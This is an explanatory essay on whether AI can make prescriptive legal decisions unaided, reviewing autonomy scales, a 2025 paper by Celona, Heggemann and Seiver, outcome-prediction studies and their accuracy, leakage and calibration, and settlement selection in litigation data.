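# Whether AI Can Make Prescriptive Legal Decisions Without Human Assistance

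## Describing, predicting and prescribing in a legal dispute

Legal decisions include a judge's ruling, a public agency's order and a party's choice to sue, settle or appeal. By the early 1960s researchers were using computers and statistics to forecast US Supreme Court rulings, and programs that applied written legal rules followed in the 1970s. Lawyers now also use language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text that answer questions and carry out tasks in words. People disagree about whether AI can go further and make legal decisions without a person judging the individual case.

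Suppose a supplier sues a company for $1 million over a cancelled contract, then offers to drop the suit for $400,000. The company's managers will want to know how similar cases ended, and they learn that suppliers won 120 of the 200 that courts in the state decided. They will also want to know how this case will probably end. Their lawyers may put the supplier's chance of winning at 45%, below the 60% in past cases, because an important email favours the company. The managers then have to decide whether to accept the offer, and they can't do that from these numbers alone. A company that would go bankrupt if it lost might gladly pay $400,000 to avoid the risk. A company with hundreds of suppliers might refuse, because settling could invite more suits.

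Saying how past cases ended is descriptive, estimating how this one will end is predictive, and saying what the company should do is prescriptive. The terms come from business analytics, and *Data-Driven Prescriptive Analytics Applications* (2024), a survey of that field, traces them to a 2010 paper. People in the field usually picture the three as a ladder, with each kind of analysis using the techniques of the one below, but better forecasts don't necessarily lead to good recommendations. Even a forecast that includes settlement as a possible outcome, like those in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026), doesn't show whether the parties should settle. A recommendation also requires a list of the company's options, such as making a counter-offer or first asking the judge to dismiss the case, and some account of the company's goals. A file of past cases contains little about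 those options and nothing about those goals.

### Who decides what

In a typical civil case in the US federal courts, the plaintiff files a complaint that describes the harm and asks the court for money or an order. The defendant generally has 21 days to answer, but can first ask the judge to dismiss the case, for example because the law recognises no such claim. In discovery, the parties exchange documents and question witnesses under oath. Either side may then ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, which the judge grants if no dispute of fact needs a trial and the law clearly favours one side. If the case reaches trial, the judge decides which evidence the jury may hear and explains the law. The jury generally decides whether the defendant is responsible and how much to award, according to *Civil Cases*, a page on the federal judiciary's website. If there is no jury, the judge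 decides these things too. The losing side can ask a court of appeals to review the result.

According to the U.S. Courts guide for journalists, the overwhelming majority of civil cases end before trial, by a judge's order or by settlement. Many disputes are therefore settled by the parties rather than decided by a court, and the public often cannot learn the terms of a settlement, or even that one took place. Judges encourage the parties to settle because trials are slow and expensive.

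That decision belongs to the client. The model rule that opens the American Bar Association's *Variations of the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct* (2021) requires a lawyer to abide by it and to consult the client about how to pursue the client's aims. Chandler writes in *The client's case*, an ethics column in the *Michigan Bar Journal*, that the lawyer's role is to counsel and inform, not to control. The official comment in the Minnesota Legislature's *Minnesota Rules of Professional Conduct* still allows a client to authorise specific steps in advance, so the company might tell its lawyer to accept anything under $350,000 without calling first. The lawyer may rely on that instruction until circumstances change materially, and the company may revoke it at any time.

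The effect of an AI system's output depends on whose role the system takes over. In the lawyer's role, it gives advice that the client can ignore. In the client's role, it commits the company's money. In the judge's role, it binds a party that may never have agreed to its use.

### Types of AI and degrees of automation

A rule-based program represents the law as statements of the form "if these conditions hold, then do this". *The benefits and dangers of using machine learning* (Zeleznikow, 2023) describes one from 1986 that expressed the British Nationality Act as a logic program to check whether a person was entitled to citizenship. Zeleznikow and a co-author objected in 1994 that the program treated the law as straightforward and unambiguous.

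Statistical models learn from decided cases. In the 1990s, Zeleznikow helped build one called Split Up, which forecast how Australian judges would divide a divorcing couple's property. The team started with 400 family law cases and kept the 103 that concerned only property. Three readers recorded the values of 94 variables from the judgments. A neural network, which adjusts the weight it gives each input until its answers fit the examples, then learned to weigh the factors as the judges had. To explain the answers, the builders added a separate structure of arguments backed by statutes and precedents, so the reasons users read did not describe how the network had reached its answer.

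The nationality program could only check entitlement, and Split Up could only forecast a division of property. A language model will respond to whatever the user types, including questions about how past cases ended, what the chances are, and whether to take the $400,000. The user, rather than the software, now determines whether the task is to describe, predict or prescribe, and may switch from prediction to prescription without noticing, by typing "what should we do?" instead of "what will happen?"

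How much a system does alone is separate from the kind of task it does. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided automatable work into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. In the company's case, software might do all of this, or it might collect past judgments and estimate the chance of losing while the board makes the choice and a lawyer sends the letter.

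Researchers have proposed several scales for grading AI autonomy. Eliot (2020), in *Legal Judgment Prediction (LJP) Amid the Advent of Autonomous AI Legal Reasoning*, graded legal AI by ability, from level 0, no automation, to level 6, superhuman legal reasoning. Word processing is at level 1, case prediction by machine learning at level 2, and a system that can reason autonomously within one field of law at level 4. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) uses five levels to grade agents (AI systems that plan and carry out tasks) by the user's remaining role. At level 2, the user and the agent share the work, and the user can take over at any point. At level 4, the agent involves the user only when it fails, encounters a high-risk situation or needs approval. At level 5, the user can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch.

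The user's role is a better measure of the risk of a bad decision than the system's ability, since a company can require approval for an excellent system and let a poor one run alone. At level 5, the system makes unaided decisions by design, meaning decisions that take effect without a person having judged the individual case. Such decisions can also occur at level 4, where an agent may have permission to settle every claim under $5,000 without asking, or a manager may click "approve" without reading the case. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists such meaningless approvals among the open problems of level 4.

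### The thesis of Celona, Heggemann and Seiver

The main claim of *Making Legal Decisions and Managing Legal Risks in an AI World* (Celona, Heggemann and Seiver, 2025) is that "AI prescriptive and unassisted decision-making, at the current time, remains quite fraught." For the prescriptive task of choosing what to do with a case, Celona, Heggemann and Seiver recommend decision analysis, a method that computes the best choice from stated alternatives, probabilities and preferences.

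The claim concerns the technology of 2025, so better systems could make it false. Celona and colleagues consider AI superior to human oversight for routine, well-understood decisions, where people's attention wanders. They warn against AI as the sole decision-maker in complex or uncertain situations. They also see limits to AI's predictions. In their view, prediction works when the data are good and come from a stable system, and when the user is forecasting large numbers of outcomes. A lawsuit is one outcome, and they call AI predictions about an individual case "highly suspect".

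The paper makes stronger claims in other passages. It says that, with present technology or any now conceived, only a person can supply the insight into where a case falls among past ones and how to improve its odds. The body of the paper says decision analysis seems the best way to prescribe, but the conclusion calls it the only solid one. The paper's evidence doesn't support these stronger claims.

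Most of the reasons Celona and colleagues give apply to any decision-maker, human or AI. Any decision-maker has to think up alternatives and has no data from the future, which depends on what the decision-maker does now. An AI system would also have to know how the client feels about risk, but so would a lawyer, who finds out by asking. Software can ask too, and the remedy the paper proposes relies on something similar. People state the alternatives, probabilities and preferences, AI works within them, and a person takes over when the system reaches their limits. The paper's closest thing to an observation of AI deciding badly is a remark Celona heard from a researcher on a US Defense Department project. The researcher's team kept correcting the algorithm's wrong choices in unusual situations, and each round of corrections uncovered just as many new ones. The pattern is worrying, but it comes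 from one talk about one military application, and the paper gives no counts.

The rest of the evidence is a survey of some two dozen software products, which the paper sorts by their main or intended use.

| Kind of software | Examples | Type of output |
|---|---|---|
| General decision analysis | DPL, TreeAge, Analytica, PrecisionTree | Prescriptive |
| Legal decision analysis | Eperoto, Mitigaze, SettleIndex | Prescriptive |
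| Legal analytics and research | Lex Machina, vLex, Westlaw Edge, Bloomberg Law, Trellis | Descriptive |
| Research combined with analytics | Lexis Context | Descriptive, AI-assisted |
| Predictive legal analytics | Pre/Dicta, Predictice, Case Law Analytics | Predictive |
| Language models and tools built on them | Harvey, Blue J, ChatGPT, Legora | "AI-driven qualitative" |

Every product in the prescriptive rows is decision-analysis software, in which the user builds a model of the choice and the program does the arithmetic. The survey found no AI product whose main purpose was to prescribe. It gives language models a separate label instead of assigning them to any of the three tasks, although they are the tools that a user can most easily ask for a recommendation. The survey therefore cannot show that AI prescribes badly.

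Celona and colleagues concede that tools are hard to sort into these categories, because creative users can put the same tool to various uses. They list Lex Machina, which mines US court records, as descriptive, for example, while Zeleznikow describes it as a company that aims to predict the cost and outcome of intellectual property suits. Products also change. Blue J, a Canadian company, once advertised outcome probabilities for tax cases and now offers research and drafting.

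The survey also found little or no evidence that anyone was using AI for litigation in the ways its promoters describe. In Lex Machina's own promotional video, only 3 of the 149 cases relevant to the example had gone to trial. But the authors searched for evidence using search engines and ChatGPT, took many product descriptions from the vendors' websites, and based the entry on ChatGPT on its answers about itself. They report no test of any product on a real case. Their failure to find evidence is only weak evidence that nobody uses AI this way, since companies have few reasons to publish how they value their disputes.

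It is a conference paper in the 2025 proceedings of Applied Human Factors and Ergonomics, and two of its three authors have a commercial interest in the answer. Celona works for the firm Decision Analysis Associates. Heggemann, a lawyer and district court judge, co-founded Eperoto, a Swedish company that appears in the survey's prescriptive rows. Eperoto sells software for building decision trees, diagrams of choices and uncertain events with a probability and a value on each path, and it offers no AI model, according to Legal IT Insider's *Start up Corner*. The company has also made videos with Celona on the power of decision analysis, according to its *Breaking New Ground*. These interests don't make the argument wrong, and people who value lawsuits for a living may well know where software fails, but the claim that decision analysis is the only solid method needs support from people with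 no commercial interest in it.

### What makes a legal decision complex or uncertain

Celona and colleagues don't define the complex or uncertain situations in which they distrust AI. *Modeling the Evolution of Legal Discretion* (Kannai, Schild and Zeleznikow, 2007) offers a scheme that helps define them. As Zeleznikow later summarised it, the scheme places a legal task on three axes: whether all the issues are known, whether there are rules for measuring and combining them, and whether the decision has two possible outcomes or many.

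Australia's age pension is an easy case. In Zeleznikow's example, a man qualifies if he is at least 67 and his income is below a threshold, so the issues are known and the rule combines them. English criminal sentencing in the 1980s and 1990s was harder, because guidelines named the relevant issues but gave judges no rule for weighing them. When Australian judges decide where a child will live after a divorce, they have few rules or none, and the answer can be any number of nights a year with each parent. Refugee status has only two outcomes, and Zeleznikow regards such decisions as harder because there is no middle course and a refusal can send a person home to be executed.

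On these axes, a decision is complex or uncertain when some of its issues are unknown or when no rule determines how to combine them. The number of outcomes has more to do with how bad a mistake would be. The axes do not cover uncertainty about the facts of a case, since the pension rule is still well defined when nobody knows what the applicant earned.

Zeleznikow accordingly considers rule-based programs suited to tasks with known issues and clear rules. In his view, machine learning works best when the issues are known but there is no rule for combining them and many outcomes are possible, provided there are plenty of ordinary decided cases to learn from. He is writing mainly about support for predictions, and he wants people to review any decision. For example, a model can learn how judges usually divide property while a person still decides who gets the house. His position therefore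 does not necessarily contradict Celona and colleagues, even though he recommends AI for cases where judges use discretion.

The company's choice is harder to classify than a division of property. Its lawyers can list the legal issues but perhaps not everything else that affects the decision, such as whether the supplier is close to bankruptcy or whether the company will need the supplier again next year. There is no rule for weighing these considerations alongside a 45% chance of losing. Besides accepting or rejecting the offer, the company can counter with $300,000, or with $350,000 and a new contract.

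## How AI predicts legal outcomes and how often it is right

The company's lawyers reached their 45% estimate by judgement. Software can produce the same kind of estimate from records of past cases. This is called outcome prediction, and it uses a statistical or language model to forecast how a court or tribunal will rule. Some systems also forecast whether the parties will settle first.

### From past cases to a probability

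The US study *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* used 102,721 civil cases filed between 1996 and 2022 in 12 states, with 835,190 filings and court orders. The researchers labelled each case as a plaintiff win (22%), a plaintiff loss (44%) or a settlement (34%). A dismissal that ended the case counted as a loss unless the record identified a settlement, so some private settlements may appear in the data as losses.

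The researchers then turned each document into features, the measurable facts a model uses. They used a language model to answer a fixed list of questions about the document, such as the area of law and the state of any pending motion, and to write a short summary. Another program converted the text into 384 numbers, so that documents with similar facts or arguments had similar numbers. These numbers let the researchers find the 10, 50 or 1,000 earlier cases most like the current one and count how often plaintiffs had won them. They also added the past results of the judge and the law firms, bringing the total to 98 features per document.

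A learning algorithm then went through the 80% of cases that began earliest and adjusted its rules until they fitted the known results. For any new document, the trained model gives a probability for each outcome, for example 30% for a win, 25% for a loss and 45% for a settlement.

The researchers tested the model on the 20% of cases that began most recently, because a company would also use it on cases newer than those in the data. They removed the document that recorded each case's result and everything filed on or after that document's date. They also calculated past win rates only from cases that had ended before the new one began. The most useful features were the plaintiffs' win rates in the most similar earlier cases, while the identities of judges and law firms added little.

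### Asking a language model

A user can also describe a case to a language model in a prompt, without training the model for the task. Tamura (2026) did this in *Learning Dispute Structure for Settlement Prediction in Financial ADR*, using complaints that customers had brought against Japanese financial firms through out-of-court dispute services. The prompt gave OpenAI's GPT-5 the customer's claim and the firm's reply, and asked for a 1 if a settlement was likely and a 0 if not. In a second version, software searched past complaints for the five most similar ones and added them to the prompt with their outcomes. This technique, called retrieval, serves the same purpose as the search for similar cases in the US study, but no trained formula determines how much the earlier cases count.

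Tamura instructed GPT-5 to answer 0 when in doubt and to output only its answer, so the experiment produced no probabilities. A party deciding how to negotiate would want a probability, because a 0 could mean a 45% chance of settlement or a 5% chance.

Retrieval may account for much of the accuracy of such systems. *DRAssist* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which language models predicted judgments better when a search system supplied relevant cases or suggested outcomes. But the search system could predict judgments better alone than with the language model.

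### Accuracy, calibration and the Brier score

Accuracy, the share of forecasts that turn out right, means little without a baseline. Suppliers won 120 of the 200 past cases like the company's, so anyone who always guesses "the supplier wins" would be right 60% of the time. A program with 62% accuracy is only two percentage points better than that guess, which makes it little more useful.

Accuracy also ignores how confident a forecast was. Forecasts are well calibrated when their probabilities match the results, so that about 70% of the cases given a 70% chance of winning are won. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, with a win counted as 1 and a loss as 0. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

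Suppose three people forecast ten lawsuits, and the suppliers win six. Anna gives every supplier a 60% chance of winning. Ben gives five suppliers an 80% chance, and four of them win. He gives the other five a 40% chance, and two of them win. Carla favours the same side as Ben in every case but is always certain.

| Forecaster | Probabilities given | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 60% every time | 60% | 0.24 |
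| Ben | 80% or 40% | 70% | 0.20 |
| Carla | 100% or 0% | 70% | 0.30 |

Ben's four wins at 80% add 0.04 each, and his one loss at 80% adds 0.64. His two wins at 40% add 0.36 each, and his three losses add 0.16 each. The total is 2.0, or 0.20 per case. Carla is as accurate as Ben, but each of her three mistakes adds a full point, so her score is worse than Anna's. Anna is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts can't help anyone tell a strong case from a weak one. A company needs a forecaster like Ben, whose numbers are reliable and vary from case to case.

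Many studies report an F1 score instead of accuracy. For settlements, the F1 score combines the share of predicted settlements that happened with the share of actual settlements that the model predicted. It runs from 0 to 1 and, like accuracy, needs to be compared with a baseline.

### Early models

Split Up, the Australian divorce program, had almost as many variables as cases to learn from. With so few cases per variable, a model can easily learn patterns that appear in the sample only by chance. Split Up's builders compared it with eight solicitors, which is too few for more than a rough check.

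Researchers later often tried to predict US Supreme Court decisions. Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, describes a contest that Theodore Ruger and colleagues held for the term that began in October 2002. A model with six features, including the issue, the types of party and the court the case came from, competed against 71 law professors and 12 appellate lawyers, who each forecast only cases in their own field. The model got 75% of the cases right and the individual experts 59%. The experts' majority view on each case was right 66% of the time. In 2017 Daniel Katz and colleagues published a model that covered almost two centuries of the Court's decisions and got 70% of cases right.

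Masha Medvedeva, Michel Vols and Martijn Wieling trained a model on the text of European Court of Human Rights judgments to predict whether a state had violated someone's rights. Its average accuracy was 75%, but this fell to between 58% and 68% when they trained it on older cases and tested it on later ones. A model that had only the judges' surnames reached 65%, so a good part of the first model's accuracy may have had little to do with the facts of the cases.

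### When the input gives away the answer

Much of the research on outcome prediction has a more basic flaw. Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, reviewed 171 papers that claimed to predict court decisions and found that only 12 used suitable data. Most of the others used text from the published judgment, typically its section on the facts. Judges write that section after deciding which witnesses to believe and which facts matter, so it already reflects the result, a problem called leakage. The company's lawyers couldn't give a model this text, because it doesn't exist until the case is over.

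Models can perform much worse when they use only facts available before the ruling. In one experiment on European Court of Human Rights cases that Medvedeva and McBride cite, the best model had an F1 score of 0.92 on facts from final judgments and 0.64 on facts that the Court had published before ruling. Among the studies that made real forecasts from text, only one exceeded 70% accuracy, reaching 75% on cases from the same court. A similar study with less data reached 65% to 68%, and two others, which used plaintiffs' claims and complaints, reached 67% and 61%.

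However, a model can score just as well when likely leaks are removed from its training data. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, studied 33,158 claims from UK employment tribunals. Their best model had an F1 score of 0.62, averaged over wins, losses and other results. They used a language model to find 200 phrases that might reveal the result, such as "claimant failed to". A model trained on those phrases alone scored 0.56, but one trained without them scored 0.62.

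The experiment's estimate of leakage is probably wrong, though it's hard to say whether it is too high or too low. A law professor who checked 30 phrases agreed with the language model on only 53% of them. One supposed giveaway, "unauthorised deduction from", looks like part of the ordinary name for a claim about unpaid wages. But the case summaries came from finished judgments, so they may contain hints that nobody listed.

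Some tests remove the ruling from the text the model reads. In *Multi-Legal-Bench*, Ovcharov (2026) gave seven language models the facts section of French decisions, mostly from France's highest civil and criminal court, and asked which of seven outcomes had followed. The models were right 30% to 41% of the time. Always choosing the most common outcome would have been right 32% of the time. The models saw at most 3,000 characters of each case, so they may have missed important information.

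A language model's training data may also have included the outcome it is asked to predict. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan, 2024) gives an example from programming. The original GPT-4 solved most of the problems that a competition website had published before the model's training data ended, but not the later ones. Court rulings and commentary on them are also public, so they may be in the training data too. Telling a model to imagine an earlier date may not help. In an example from *TEMPO* (2026), a paper about testing models on past events, the task was to forecast a disability-benefits case as of 4 June 2018, but the evidence for one forecast included an appeal ruling from that August and a petition to the Supreme Court from that October.

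### Results from 2026: complaints and ordinary lawsuits

Tamura's study covered 10,307 complaints, of which 47% settled. GPT-5 had an F1 score of 0.72 from the prompt alone and 0.75 with five similar cases. A smaller language model that Tamura had trained on past complaints scored 0.73. These figures differ widely between industries. The last column below is a baseline calculated from the settlement rates, assuming the F1 scores measure how well the models identify settlements.

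| Complaints | Share settled | Trained model | GPT-5 with similar cases | Always guessing "settles" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 47% | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Life insurance | 28% | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Banking | 63% | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Securities | 60% | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

Both systems did far better than the baseline on life insurance, but neither matched it on banking. The trained model did better than GPT-5 on securities complaints, perhaps because the products were so varied that the search found few close matches for GPT-5. Tamura divided the complaints at random instead of by date, so the trained model may have learned from complaints later than the ones it had to predict. Tamura acknowledges that GPT-5 may have seen some of these public records in training.

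*Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* is stronger evidence, because it used only documents filed before the outcome and tested the model on later cases. The outcome the model rated most probable was correct for 61% of documents. Always guessing "settlement", the most common outcome in the test cases, would have been correct for 45%. A simpler model without the text or the records of judges and law firms reached 58%, so the comparison with earlier cases added three percentage points.

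A small group of cases was much more predictable than the average. When the model gave a plaintiff win a probability above 90%, it was right 97% of the time, and for losses it was right 95% of the time. For these cases, it is too sweeping to call AI predictions about an individual case "highly suspect", as Celona and colleagues did. But only about one document in twenty received a forecast this strong, and some of these forecasts may have come after a ruling that had nearly decided the case. When the predicted probability was in the middle of the range, the model was right about half the time.

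The dispute between the company and its supplier would probably be among the harder ones to predict, because cases with corporate parties were the least predictable. Contract cases were neither especially easy nor especially hard. Waiting for more documents might not help, because among cases of similar length, forecasts were no more certain late in the case than at the start. The researchers couldn't tell whether the remaining uncertainty came from the law or from information the parties had kept to themselves.

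### Results from 2026: the Supreme Court

Stiglitz trained an open language model on Supreme Court cases from the 2010 to 2023 terms, using the briefs, the lower court's decision and the transcript of the oral argument. When he tested it on the 2024 term, it got 82% of the cases right, compared with 76% for a website that pools people's forecasts. Those people could also use news and commentary that came out after the oral argument, when the model's forecast was already final.

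However, the Court reverses most of the decisions it agrees to review, and always guessing "reverse" would have been right in 73% of the cases. When Stiglitz rebuilt the two older models for the same term, Ruger's got 72% right and Katz's 75%, so neither was much better than that guess. His own model got 46 cases right, five more than the guess, but the term had only 56 cases. The model recognised just 7 of the 15 cases in which the Court upheld the lower court.

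The model's probabilities for individual justices' votes had a Brier score of 0.17 (lower is better). Stiglitz compares this with the 0.35 scored by predicting reversal with certainty every time, which is a weak baseline. Giving every vote a 65% chance of reversal, the average for the term, would have scored about 0.23, so the model is still better, but by a smaller margin. Stiglitz also used other language models to extract information from the filings. If their training data included news of the 2024 rulings, some information about the results could have leaked into the features.

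The surest way to avoid this problem is to use rulings that came after a model's release. In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every case argued in the term that began in October 2025, after all four models were released. Some forecasts were surprisingly accurate, but Stillwell and Harrington concluded that the usual measures overstated the models' ability. Much of the models' success in predicting individual justices' votes came from the Court's familiar ideological divisions, not from analysis of the case. The models also predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically prominent cases that the Court decided on narrow technical grounds. This is a serious weakness for litigants, because a technical point may decide their case.

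*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* reported in early 2025 that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 agreed with the court in 46% to 54% of cases. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), Zheng, Lee and colleagues gave ten newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, the facts and the legal question from 110 Supreme Court cases in which the justices had disagreed. The models agreed with the Court in 77% to 97% of them. But the Court had decided all of these cases by June 2025, and the models had very likely seen many of the rulings in training, so it is hard to say how much better models have become at forecasting.

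A second test by Zheng and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They gave the models a profile of an unnamed justice's legal philosophy, drawn from past opinions, and asked how that justice would answer the question. Accuracy ranged from 52% to 71%, compared with the 50% a model would get without the profile. For justices who had dissented, the best model's accuracy was only 57%. The models often gave the Court's actual answer even when the justice in the profile had rejected it. They may have reproduced the ruling from their training data, or the summary of the facts may have favoured the winning side.

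### How well lawyers forecast

A model doesn't have to be very accurate to be useful if the lawyers it would assist are worse. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* cites research by Jane Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues (2010) and Randall Kiser and colleagues (2008) suggesting that lawyers' estimates about their own cases tend to be overconfident and are often poorly calibrated. Parties who reject a settlement offer also frequently get a worse result at trial than the offer. This is weaker evidence of bad forecasting than it seems, because a company that refuses to pay $400,000 and then loses $1 million may have had a good chance of winning. The comparison also leaves out cases that settled, and the lawyers in many of those may have judged the odds well.

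Studies that compare people with models have had mixed results. A simple model predicted more accurately than Ruger's experts. The public forecasters of the 2024 term were less accurate than Stiglitz's model on cases but more accurate on individual votes, with 81% right against 74%. In the employment tribunal study by Watson and colleagues, two legal experts scored about 0.51, below the best trained model's 0.62. The experts had the same input as the model, a description of the claim a few words long and a summary of the facts that averaged about 80 words, which is less than a lawyer would normally rely on to advise a client.

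None of these contests involved lawyers forecasting their own cases with access to the client's documents. Such lawyers may know about a damaging email that no court filing mentions, but they also have a stake in the result. Their forecasts are also hard to score because, as Medvedeva and McBride point out, lawyers rarely give a number and usually add caveats. The company's lawyers did give a number. If they recorded it along with their estimates in other cases, the company could eventually check whether suppliers given a 45% chance win about 45% of the time.

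## Why a forecast from past cases may not fit the present one

A model can do well on thousands of past cases and still give the company a misleading figure for its dispute with the supplier. Celona and colleagues set three conditions for reliable prediction: good data, a stable system and a large number of outcomes to predict.

The demand for many outcomes is the easiest to answer, because a forecast can be well founded even for a single suit. An insurer that defends 1,000 unrelated suits, each with a 45% chance of losing, will almost certainly lose between 400 and 500 of them. The company has only one suit, but its 45% forecast can be as well founded as each of the insurer's. However, the company lacks the insurer's ability to absorb a loss, and it doesn't have enough results to check whether its forecasts are good. Good data and a stable system are harder to find in litigation.

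### Settlement selection

Celona and colleagues illustrate poor data with the Lex Machina search in which only 3 of 149 relevant cases had gone to trial. They also write that almost all cases settle on confidential terms, but this claim overstates the problem. Klerman and Lee (2025), in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, put the settlement rate at around two-thirds in the US and often at 20% or lower in other countries. Judges end many cases on motions such as summary judgment, and those rulings leave a public record. Some of the 146 cases that didn't go to trial may therefore have ended in rulings that a model could learn from.

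A bigger problem is that the few cases that reach judgment differ from the many that settle. The resulting distortion, called settlement selection, can be large. Suppose 1,000 suppliers have disputes with their customers. Of these, 600 have strong claims, with a 90% chance of winning at trial, and 400 have doubtful claims, with a 50% chance. Both sides can usually recognise a strong claim, so they settle 98% of those but only 80% of the doubtful ones.

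| Claims | Number | Settled | Tried | Won at trial | Wins if all were tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 600 | 588 | 12 | about 11 | 540 |
| Doubtful | 400 | 320 | 80 | 40 | 200 |
| All | 1,000 | 908 | 92 | about 51 | 740 |

Suppliers win about 55% of the disputes that reach trial, but they would have won 74% of all disputes if every one had been tried. A company that has just received an offer doesn't yet know whether its own dispute will reach trial. If it knows nothing else about the claim, its best estimate of the supplier's chances is therefore 74%. If it uses the 55% from the court records instead, it will underestimate those chances and may refuse an offer that it should have accepted.

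A model that could distinguish strong claims from doubtful ones would avoid this mistake. But it would have only 12 trials of strong claims to learn from, even though most of the disputes involve such claims.

Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, offered an explanation of why close cases go to trial. In their model, each side estimates how far the facts lie from the line between liability and no liability, and each makes some error. The case goes to trial if

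*P*ₚ − *P*d > (*C* − *S*) / *J*

where *P*ₚ and *P*d are the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning, *C* is what a trial would cost the two sides together, *S* is what settling would cost them, and *J* is the sum at stake.

Suppose a trial would cost the company and the supplier $300,000 in total, and settling would cost them $50,000. Settling would save them $250,000, which is 25% of the $1 million at stake, so they will go to trial only if the supplier's estimate of its chance of winning is more than 25 percentage points above the company's estimate. When the facts lie close to the line, a modest disagreement about them might put the supplier's estimate at 50% and the company's at 16%, a gap of 34 points, so they go to trial. When the facts clearly favour the supplier, a disagreement of the same size about the facts might put the estimates at 99.9%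 and 98%, a gap of only 1.9 points, so they settle.

Priest and Klein also predicted that, if both sides had equal stakes, plaintiffs' win rate at trial would approach 50% as the parties' forecasts became more accurate. They thought real litigation was close to this limit because about 1% of cases went to trial, and they inferred that the rest settled. Most later studies of trials have found win rates other than 50%. *Toward a taxonomy of disputes* tested the model in more detail and found that it fitted four of six types of case. Chang and Hubbard, in *Does the Priest and Klein Model Travel?*, describe the support from earlier tests as qualified.

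The more basic claim, that tried cases are not a random sample of disputes, has held up much better. It is hard to test because settled cases have no verdicts. In perhaps the best test, according to Klerman and Lee, David Studdert and Michelle Mello asked experts to look for medical errors in the files of malpractice claims, including settled ones. Only 10% of the claims that involved an error went to trial, compared with 23% of those that didn't. Klerman did another test using cases from the thirteenth century, when judges began to take jury verdicts in private prosecutions that the parties had already settled. Those verdicts differed sharply from the ones in cases that had not settled.

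Eric Helland, Klerman and Lee found little or no selection of cases for trial when they studied confidential closing statements from New York City cases in which the lawyers worked for a share of the proceeds. The average settlement was almost the same as the average award at trial multiplied by the chance of winning.

The distortion can go in either direction, so there is no standard correction. In theory, the side with better information should win more of the cases that go to trial. A doctor who knows he made a mistake will want to settle, while one who knows he didn't will be more willing to go to trial, so trials make patients' claims look weaker than they are. If plaintiffs are better informed, trials can make claims look stronger than they are.

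Trial records can still show changes in the quality of claims, even though settled cases are missing from them. Peter Siegelman and John Donohue expected employment discrimination suits to be weaker in recessions, when people who lose their jobs struggle to find new ones and have more reason to sue. Plaintiffs did win a smaller share of trials in those years.

### Choosing the comparison group

The company's managers learned that suppliers had won 120 of 200 cases in the state, or 60%. Suppose that 50 of those cases concerned goods made to order, as this one does, and suppliers won 35 of them, or 70%. The judge in the company's case decided 20 of the 200, and suppliers won 8 of those, or 40%. All three figures are correct, but each would lead to a different forecast. The lawyers could look for made-to-order cases before the same judge, but they might find only three, which is too few for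 a reliable forecast.

A narrower group of past cases resembles the present case more closely, but chance has more influence on its win rate. Eight wins in 20 cases before one judge could plausibly come from a long-run win rate anywhere from about 20% to about 60%.

*Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) explains how machine learning handles this trade-off. When researchers fit the model, they add a penalty for complicated rules and large weights, so a feature such as the judge's name counts for little unless the data strongly support it. To choose the size of the penalty, they divide the past cases into several parts. They fit the model with different penalties on all but one part, then keep the penalty that gives the best forecasts for the part they left out.

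Celona and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that AI can't tell you how your case might fall relative to the sample. A forecasting model places a new case among past ones, using whatever features the records contain. The US study of civil litigation did this by searching for similar earlier cases.

However, the model can only select from the cases it has, and Kapoor and colleagues note that there may be few from any one jurisdiction. Adding cases from elsewhere can distort the forecast. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of the Public Safety Assessment, a score US courts use to judge how risky it would be to release someone before trial. Its developers used 1.5 million cases from across the country. In Cook County, Illinois, the rate of violent reoffending is a tenth of the rate in those data, so a score that is right on average could greatly exaggerate the danger there.

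### Changes in the law, the judges and the parties

Suppose the state legislature passes a law that makes it easier to cancel a contract by email. Courts decided all 200 earlier cases under the old rule, so a statistical model can't learn the new law's effect until courts have applied it. A lawyer or a language model can read the law immediately and adjust the forecast, but neither has any evidence of how judges will interpret it.

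Courts also change without new legislation, as judges retire and precedents accumulate. This may partly explain why the model of European Court of Human Rights decisions became less accurate on later cases. *Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law* describes a study of appellate judges who later joined the US Supreme Court. Judges whose earlier opinions used precedents in the most Republican way were 32 percentage points more likely to cast conservative votes than those who used them in the most Democratic way. A new judge probably matters less in the company's case, since judges' identities added little to forecasts of ordinary civil suits.

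Forecasts can become less reliable once people act on them. In *Big Data, Machine Learning, and the Credibility Revolution in Empirical Legal Studies*, Copus, Hübert and Laqueur list this threat to prediction as Campbell's law, which holds that people distort a measure once decisions depend on it. If many companies settled the suits their software rated as dangerous, the remaining trials would no longer resemble those the software had learned from. Suppliers' lawyers might also start wording their complaints like the ones that had frightened companies into paying.

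### Facts missing from the record

A lawyer may know things that no database contains. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, divides the information behind a forecast into recorded facts, which a person and an algorithm can both use, and facts that only the person sees, such as a defendant's remorse. But people also react to things that do little to predict the outcome, including a defendant's manner, and tiredness can affect their judgement. The extra facts give a person an advantage only if they improve the forecast more than these reactions and tiredness worsen it.

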